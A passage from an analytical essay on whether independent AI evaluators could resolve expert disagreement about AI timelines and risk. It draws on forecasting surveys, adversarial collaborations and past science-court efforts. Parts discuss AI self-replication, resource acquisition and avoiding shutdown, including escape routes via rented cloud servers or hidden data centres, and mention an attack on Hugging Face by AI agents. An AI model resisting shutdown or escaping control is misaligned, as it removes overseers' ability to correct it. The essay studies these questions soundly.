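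Respondents in the same wave also forecast progress on a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It measures the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

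A shared measure therefore led even groups that disagreed about AI's importance to make similar forecasts for the next few months. They agreed less about the longer term. The median expert expected 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Agreement also did not make the forecasts accurate, since all three groups had expected the year's progress to take much longer than three weeks.

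Experts had underestimated AI progress before. In the survey's fourth wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to reach 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert had also predicted a score of 75% for 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The best score was 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a member of the panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

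The two groups could have converged without either persuading the other. If everyone's forecasts were too slow and the superforecasters' were the slowest, the superforecasters would move towards the experts simply by correcting their larger error.

### How wording and selection change the answer

The panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The white paper reported this figure as the chance the average expert gave that scenario, and readers misunderstood what became the panel's most quoted early result.

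The share of the panel that a forecaster expects to pick "rapid" is different from the probability that most of the panel will pick it. A forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" should answer 23%, even though he sees almost no chance that most of the panel will. A forecaster should also answer 23% if he sees a 23% chance of an upheaval so obvious that everybody would pick "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and launch announcement after critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed this out. The eighth wave avoided the problem in a question about artificial general intelligence by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that it existed before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%.

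Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and the question offered no option for less progress. One of the white paper's authors replied that panelists had only to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The reply is a reasonable defense of the question, but it also shows that experts disagreed about what AI could do at the time, and an evaluator could help with that kind of disagreement.

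Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's blog summary of a later wave made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability and left out the full report's qualifications. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the matter, but readers can easily check the complaint against the full report.

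The wording of a survey question can change forecasts more than years of evidence do. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which there was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task. When asked instead about machines that could do every occupation, they gave 2098. These similar-sounding questions produced answers 56 years apart, while eight years of AI progress had moved the first answer by only 19 years. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. A single survey's figure for the risk is therefore weak evidence. Changes in the answers to an identically worded question are more informative, because any distortion from the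 wording probably affects both rounds.

Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, who asked 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 types of harm. The specialists thought that, if current trends continued, 18 of these harms were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or something comparable. People who choose to specialise in a danger tend to take it seriously, so a sceptic would discount this result, much as someone worried about AI would discount a survey of AI investors.

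That study also let participants see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over three rounds, but they still disagreed about priorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when each expert listed their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. If the experts had chosen at random, each of the 24 risks would have appeared on about 12.5% of lists.

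### One camp revises its forecasts

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, publishes dated forecasts and has revised them several times, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described AI taking over its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had moved its forecasts later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030". Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

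One milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August his median was November 2027, while his colleagues Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland still gave January 2029 and January 2030 respectively (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The medians within this small and alarmed group were thus over two years apart.

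The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They say the biggest reason for their new forecasts was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

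This is a clear case of an outside evaluator's finding quickly changing experts' minds. AI companies had already described their own acceleration, but Lifland and his colleagues gave METR's estimate more weight than anything else. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a large part of this change should have come months earlier, based on the companies' evidence. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

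The AI Futures Project was already alarmed and trusted METR, though, so this is not a case of an evaluator persuading the other side. Under its own model, an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Either the model or the inferred acceleration had to be badly off, and the group mostly blamed the model. Someone with less trust in METR could reasonably have blamed the estimate, especially since METR itself thought a much smaller speed-up possible.

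In an earlier pilot study, METR helped to collect forecasts on a related question. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, to a threefold acceleration in a measure of AI progress by 2029 (METR, 2025). A doubling at one company in 2026 does not settle that question, but it should raise both groups' forecasts. A follow-up with the same people would show whether sceptical forecasters accept METR's number.

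Comparable revisions by prominent sceptics are hard to find. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's advances in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus had also dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Neither report shows how many of these people used to be sceptics.

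Some sceptics may have had little reason to revise their views. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to do very well on benchmarks but doubted that the scores would translate into economic change. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. A forecast of high scores and a largely unchanged economy would therefore have been right so far. Future changes in jobs and output will test that view, and sceptics could make the test fair by publishing the dates and numbers that would prove them wrong, as the AI Futures Project does.

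## Structured debates between AI experts who disagree

People can more easily name the results that would prove them wrong when an opponent presses them to. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to argue for eight weeks and look for such results together. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views design together to find or test what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

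### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics came from the institute's 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

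All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics and the concerned participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk before the debate, and during it most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

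The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate itself probably caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five forecasts rose and four fell, not counting one that rose only because of a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell slightly, although their median rose. The project also had no comparison group of similar people who did not debate, so nobody can separate the debate's effect from that of the news.

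Field suggested that sceptics doubt the danger because they do not know the arguments for it. The 11 sceptics in this project spent the equivalent of two working weeks on those arguments, and afterwards each side could summarise the other's case roughly as the other side would have put it. The two sides still disagreed enormously. This is a small test of Field's suggestion, but a far better one than showing people a short passage. The concerned participants had no matching reading list and put in less than half the time, so the project is weaker evidence on whether studying the sceptical case thoroughly would have reduced their concern.

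### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes, and prepared four questions more carefully for forecasts of about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely the participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

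Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, she would put the risk at 6.2%, and if it doesn't, at 29.7%. These average back to her present estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

If she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it today. A question is therefore useful to her if its two possible answers would lead her to very different estimates and neither answer is already certain.

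The researchers scored this usefulness by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. The standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is its entropy,

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At 25% it is 0.811. It would fall to 0.335 if the event happened and rise to 0.878 if it didn't, for an average of 0.769. The question should thus remove about 5% of her uncertainty, where an infallible oracle on AI catastrophe would remove all of it. About half of the concerned participants had a question at least this good somewhere in the set. For the median sceptic, the best question removed nearly 10%, though of a much smaller uncertainty.

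Some popular topics made no difference to the median participant's estimate of the risk on either side. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the government would require tests before release. A participant who imagines such a testing law in 2030 may think that it makes AI safer but also that something alarming must have happened to get it passed, so the result doesn't really show what participants thought of testing itself.

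### The best shared question was about an evaluator

The question that most reduced disagreement between the two sides was whether the evaluator METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the most promising question in the set for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

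The researchers illustrate it with the pair for whom its effect was typical, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the pair's forecasts of the finding into a single probability of 22.17% and calculated that the gap should shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. A simple weighted average of the two later gaps gives 21.67. The published figure is lower, apparently because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converted the result back into points.

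The expected one-point reduction in the gap is an average of two larger changes. If METR finds the abilities, the gap grows by almost eight points, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks by three and a half. Yael accounts for nearly all of the change in both cases. The finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a large change by sceptics' standards, but he thinks there is only a 1% chance that METR will find the abilities.

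The expected reduction in the gap also depends on whose forecast of the finding one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap afterwards is 22.7 points, the same as now, because she cannot expect to change her own mind on average and Blake barely changes his. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. In general, if two people agree on how probable a test result is, they cannot expect that result, on average, to bring them closer. Another pair, Riley and Flint, gave the METR finding chances of 55% and 1%, and the researchers expected the answer to remove 23% of their disagreement.

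This evidence is discouraging for the arbiter proposal's claim that accepted findings narrow disagreement. Both sides helped choose the question and an outside evaluator would answer it, yet about 95% of the typical gap would remain. If ten findings each independently removed 5% of the remaining gap, 60% of the original gap would be left, and the project did not find ten questions that good. For the median pair, 15 of the 37 questions would on average have widened the gap. The researchers did not ask what people would believe after several surprising findings in a row, and such a series might well have a larger effect than the separate answers suggest.

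An evaluator could improve the odds of changing experts' views by choosing tests whose results the two sides predict differently. It also has an advantage over a debater, because the sceptics tended to distrust long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

### Forecasting one's own change of mind

These numbers are people's guesses about how they would react to hypothetical news, and the guesses were not very stable. Participants considered the METR question twice in slightly different words, first for ten minutes and later for about an hour. Between the two versions, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of the finding fell from 40% to 25%, and its median estimate of the risk if METR found nothing rose from 12% to almost 23%. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk after the finding rose from 0.25% to 1%.

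Answers changed even more on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. In the quick version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37%. In the longer version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Perhaps people who thought for longer decided that smaller disasters would provoke a useful response. Not everybody answered every question, so part of these differences may reflect who replied.

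People could misjudge in either direction how much new evidence will change their minds. A sceptic may expect a demonstration to alarm him, then decide after seeing it that the set-up was artificial. One sceptic listed his reservations in advance: that a model might only barely have the three abilities, that having them is different from using them, and that the finding would make people strengthen their safeguards. On the other hand, the AI Futures Project changed some of its forecasts by years because of METR's surprising estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

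The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. AI has since done so. Both groups had predicted that this would hardly affect their view of the risk, and the researchers could go back to them now, without waiting until 2030, to ask whether it did.

### What would count as a yes

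The METR question is vague about what counts as avoiding deactivation in the wild. A program can do it by renting servers from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever somebody deletes one, or by breaking into guarded private data centres and hiding there. The second is much harder, especially for a large model that needs specialised chips. If METR reported the easier feat, Blake could say he had meant the harder one.

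Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret a "yes" answer according to what they already believe. If told that an AI had resisted being switched off, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how hard such judgements could be. It seems to match part of what the question describes, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things.

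A "no" answer is also ambiguous, because the question is about what evaluators conclude. If companies refused the evaluators access, or the evaluators ran out of money, the answer could be no even if the models were dangerous.

The concerned participants disagreed about whether a yes should make them more or less worried about AI risk. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that testing was good enough to catch the problem by 2030. A question about explosive economic growth, defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a year before 2070, divided people in the same way. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought lower, and four thought neither. An evaluator cannot settle these disagreements about what a result would mean for risk.

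### Waiting for one's friends

For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk of extinction would go to 1% if the tournament's superforecasters came to put it at 5% or more. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs. But seven of the nine sceptics who considered those five researchers said that their change of mind would make no difference. The study's researchers expected the answer to the question about safety researchers to widen the typical gap between the groups by about 10%, the worst result in the set. The concerned group gave more weight to superforecasters than the sceptics gave to safety researchers, though less than it gave to its own side.

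This is more direct evidence than the congressional hearings that the AI camps rely on their own experts, because the participants said whose opinion would sway them. That reliance need not be tribal loyalty. If a friend whose judgement you trust suddenly becomes alarmed, she has probably learned something you haven't. An evaluator might therefore persuade a whole camp by persuading a few people the camp respects. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a finding that privately convinces many sceptics could change very few forecasts.

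It is unclear how far any of this applies outside the project. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly and seemed good at discussing their disagreement, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped choose the participants on the side closest to its own views. Most of the sceptics were professional-quality forecasters and all of the concerned participants were domain experts, so a difference between the camps may be a difference between generalists and specialists. The institute also did not set out to recruit accelerationists, populists or AI ethics researchers. Politicians have to consider voters and donors, so they would probably be less open than participants who were paid by the hour to listen.

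### What happens in other fields

Beliefs usually change slowly in adversarial collaborations. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

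Some of this is presumably self-flattery, but the results may also have been mixed. One arbiter who had worked on several projects said they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Arbiters are neutral colleagues who settle disputes over the design, keep the work moving and sometimes analyse the data, in one case without knowing which experimental condition was which. This job is more modest than issuing findings that everyone must accept, and an AI evaluator could do it for two camps without having any opinion on extinction.

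The 34% figure is probably too high for adversarial collaborations in general. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, and everyone who replied had worked on a project that was published or nearly finished. The sample leaves out people who quarrelled and gave up, and people who refused to start because they suspected they would lose. The scholars also reported their own changes of mind from memory. Tetlock also helped run the AI collaboration, and he and Clark have long promoted the method, although they report its disappointments frankly.

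The scholars had an advantage over the AI debaters because they ran experiments. One reported that the joint work had shown that a decision in their own team's analysis partly caused the conflicting results. The 2023 debaters produced no new data about AI and could only exchange arguments and imagine future data, so it is less surprising that they kept their views. The wider record suggests that even with data, they might have narrowed their claims, with few changing their minds. Still, 27 of the 29 scholars would do such joint work again, nine of them only in the right circumstances, and none thought it was worse than their usual research.

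### Near agreement and distant disagreement

The 2023 participants agreed about much more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would do terrible harm in the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives miserable. What differed was the timing:

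| When AI does terrible harm | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large animals that died out after a cleverer species arrived. No test of an AI model bears directly on which starting point is the better guide.

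Kokotajlo, Lifland, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues reported much the same pattern in a joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where three of the writers tried to find near-term predictions they strongly disagreed about and, to their surprise, could not. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, then drafted a list of what they had in common.

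They agreed that AI would remain a "normal" technology until the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply, and that AI would not be normal at all if it reached that level within a decade. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris.

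They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, legal cover for outside safety researchers and more technical expertise in government. They also opposed giving current AI control over critical systems and thought that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They backed audits even though they all expected AI systems to keep having aims their makers did not intend, often in ways that evaluations miss. People can therefore support independent evaluation without expecting it to catch every problem or settle their disagreements.

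The two sides still disagreed on several points. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory, because developing it requires long experience of the real world, which limits the pace of progress. Kokotajlo's side expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on several kinds of control over AI systems, while Kokotajlo's side expects controls to fail against systems much smarter than people unless those systems have the right aims.

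The failed workshop helps explain why a trusted evaluator might do so little to resolve the disagreement between these camps, since both expected much the same results in the near term. Self-improving AI looks like the best subject for tests that would distinguish between their predictions about AI's future. Kapoor and Narayanan have written that they are more likely to be wrong about that future if AI learns to improve itself. The two sides should expect different results if an evaluator tracked how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing and whether progress speeds up in proportion or stalls for lack of real-world data.

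Agreement between opponents does not guarantee accuracy either. The writers thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even then AI would not be making scientific discoveries by itself. In mathematics, it already has. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts earlier. Unless Kapoor and Narayanan have moved theirs as far, the two sides agree on less than they did in 2025. That would weaken the essay but help evaluators, because the two sides would finally be predicting different things about the next year or two.

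### Definitions and triggers

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to end such stalemates. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes debates about timelines, capabilities and risks, and proposes to get beyond disagreements over definitions. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They argue that people will need a way of living with AI that keeps them in meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation under the same title, writes that the quarrel between those who want to race ahead and those who fear extinction often obscures the more important question of what humanity must keep in reserve whatever happens.

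Definitions explain part of the disagreement. The 2023 groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe by 2100, but by a factor of less than five for the broader list of terrible harms by the same date. Reporting only the narrower question would make the groups look much further apart than reporting the broader one.

But clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. ThinkTankWeekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises another RAND report, which traces experts' positions to three questions: whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development. According to the summary, experts still disagree about these questions even when they share the same information, as they did in 2023. Evaluators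 can help answer the first and third questions, but answering the second mostly requires economic statistics.

The same RAND report recommends tying policies to observable triggers, which lets people agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. For example, a law might pause AI development, at a cost of $100 billion, only if an evaluator found the three abilities in the METR question. The median sceptic, who gives this a 1% chance, would expect the law to cost $1 billion. The median concerned participant would expect it to cost $25 billion and would gladly pay that for protection in the situation he fears most. Both could vote for the law while continuing to disagree about extinction.

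A sceptic might still refuse, because the finding would raise his estimate of the risk only to 1%, which he might not think justifies a pause. Some of the 2023 sceptics, however, said that 1% was already a high risk. The greater difficulty is that each side has a strong reason to dispute the evaluator's answer once $100 billion depends on it. Legislators would need to decide in writing, before the test, whether a model that merely keeps renting new servers counts as having avoided shutdown.

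## Neutral technical bodies in earlier disputes

Long before anyone proposed an arbiter for AI, governments and universities asked neutral experts to settle factual disputes with billions of dollars or military secrets at stake. Scholars of such disputes tend to be pessimistic about the results. Some of the neutral bodies did settle a question, though usually a smaller one than the question in dispute.

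### How expertise can feed a dispute

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) cites a 1975 work by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, among other studies, for the view that facts cannot overcome disputes over values and interests, and may reinforce them. Nelkin (1986), in *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie*, treats expertise as an essential political resource, which gives power to whoever controls the production of knowledge. If she is right, each side has good reason to find its own experts. Residents who could once say only that they didn't want a power station nearby can then dispute its safety calculations, which makes the contest fairer but may also prolong it.

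Sarewitz argues that this happens even when every scientist is honest and competent. Nature is so complicated that respectable facts can support many positions, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". In one of his examples, oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean. Biologists and environmentalists feared that the noise would harm whales. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, while the biologists felt vindicated.

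The problem in that case was the Council's finding, not its neutrality. The finding was about equally likely whether or not the noise harmed whales, so it should not have changed anyone's mind.

Sarewitz's other main example is a thought experiment in which a team of disinterested experts counts Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election. Florida decided the election, and George W. Bush's certified lead there was 537 votes out of almost six million. Officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or too many. The experts would have had to decide what counts as a valid vote, and everybody would have searched their backgrounds for political bias. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* later found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the outcome because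 they accepted the courts' authority.

The recount also offers some support for an arbiter, since counting the ballots produced an answer once somebody had fixed the criteria. The problem was that the two parties were choosing criteria when they could already guess which candidate each one would favour. Sarewitz also drew his examples from controversies that had stayed controversial, such as climate change and genetically modified crops, so his list would not have included a dispute that experts had settled quickly.

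### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz was more hopeful. He first suggested an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967, and it later became known as the science court. Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976), in *The Science Court Experiment*, published the plan of a presidential task force for trying it out on real policy disputes. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Each side in a dispute chooses an expert advocate, called a case manager.
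2. The case managers submit statements of fact. A panel of judges, who are scientists from neighbouring fields, checks that the statements contain no value judgements.
3. Each case manager accepts or challenges the other's statements, and a referee tries to resolve differences that are only about wording. Statements that nobody challenges stand as fact.
4. The case managers argue about the remaining statements in public and question each other's evidence.
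5. The judges publish the accepted facts, their opinions on the disputed ones, and a list of what science cannot yet answer.

Kantrowitz (1977) explained in *Science Court Experiment* that the science court would make no policy decisions or recommendations. For a nuclear power plant, it might estimate how many cancers the radiation would cause each year, and politicians would decide how many were acceptable in exchange for the electricity.

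Critics replied that nobody can separate facts from values cleanly, and that the court would hinder both science and policymaking. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, answer that a court needs to remove only blatant value judgements, because values that all sides share do no harm. They worry more about claims that nobody could refute. For example, one opponent of supersonic aircraft proposed that the court consider whether the planes would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that any reduction, however tiny, would have confirmed.

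Kantrowitz had his own views on the disputes he wanted the court to hear. In *The Separation of Facts*, he argues that hopes lead people to run tests, while fears lead to restrictions that often prevent tests, so untested fears accumulate. An opponent of a new technology might reasonably have suspected that the court's purpose was to dispel such fears.

The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had served on the task force, tried acting as referee in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two scientists at a veterans' hospital, said the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people living nearby. Four other experts said the fields were safe. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

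Mazur asked both sides for lists of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker sent one. They claimed that such fields can affect the human body, that these lines probably would, and that nobody could show the effects to be harmless. The other experts objected that this was too vague to test. Marino and Becker then wrote a second list, in which they predicted that people exposed for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nerve function, and behaviour. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to call false. A third thought it was still almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment.

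The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent ruled out any biological effect, but he told Mazur that he did not.

Mazur then invited the experts to debate the list, and the power lines' defenders refused. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Another feared that a hearing would lend Marino's arguments a credibility they did not deserve, and a third feared that an untested court might "go wrong". Critics of the power lines helped to write this account, so it may not be entirely fair to the defenders, but it quotes their reasons for refusing.

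Nobody established the science court, and Mazur's trial suggests one reason. The court could not compel anyone to take part, and a side that is already winning has little to gain from a hearing. Mazur and colleagues did not expect such a court to change the minds of people already in the dispute, but they thought a credible report could still sway the public who had not taken a side. Most Americans have not taken a side on who should judge AI systems.

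### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 researchers at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities, followed for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. In 1995 a study of 552,138 adults in 154 cities, using data from the American Cancer Society, found a corresponding difference of 17%. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel.

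The dispute became bitter in 1997, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies to set new limits on fine particles. Critics said the researchers might not have allowed properly for smoking or lack of exercise, and had measured pollution over too few years. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted Harvard and the Cancer Society to share the data with other analysts, and some critics wanted it made public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

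In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later made the same request. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from the motor industry, whose funders at the time were 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the work that followed.

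It first appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies but allowed people who had criticised them. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. A separate advisory board included another critic, as well as people from Mobil, the car workers' union and the EPA.

Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The overseers screened the best applicants for ties to Harvard, advocacy on the new limits and authorship of the EPA's scientific review, and chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski. In March 1998 everyone signed a data agreement that let Krewski's team use the original records on a secure computer system but required it to return or destroy its copies afterwards. Harvard's researchers could answer questions and publish comments but could not take part in the analysis. Krewski's team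 presented its plan for public comment that April, and a different panel reviewed the results.

Krewski's team began with an audit and found only a few errors, which made no material difference. Using the original methods, it got a 28% difference in death rates for the six cities, where Harvard had reported 26%, and 18% for the Cancer Society data, where the published figure was 17%. It then tried many other methods and added variables that the original researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths survived, but some of these analyses weakened it:

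- It shrank when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, which had its own link to deaths.
- It also shrank when the team allowed for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to resemble each other.
- In the six cities, it dropped substantially when the team accounted for the general fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant.

The reanalysis also confirmed two studies whose results differed. The pollution gap between the cleanest and dirtiest city was 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre of air in the Harvard study and 24.5 in the Cancer Society study. If risk rises by a constant percentage with each microgram, the reanalysed figures imply about 14% more deaths per 10 micrograms in the Harvard data and about 7% more in the Cancer Society data. Confirming the arithmetic in both studies could not explain the difference.

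The motor industry and the EPA had both helped pay for the report, which upheld the studies behind the new limits, an unwelcome result for the industry, and suggested that fine particles might not be the only pollutant responsible, an unwelcome one for the EPA. By the logic of Calvert's surprising adviser, these unwelcome findings are better evidence of the institute's honesty than its description of itself as "independent and unbiased".

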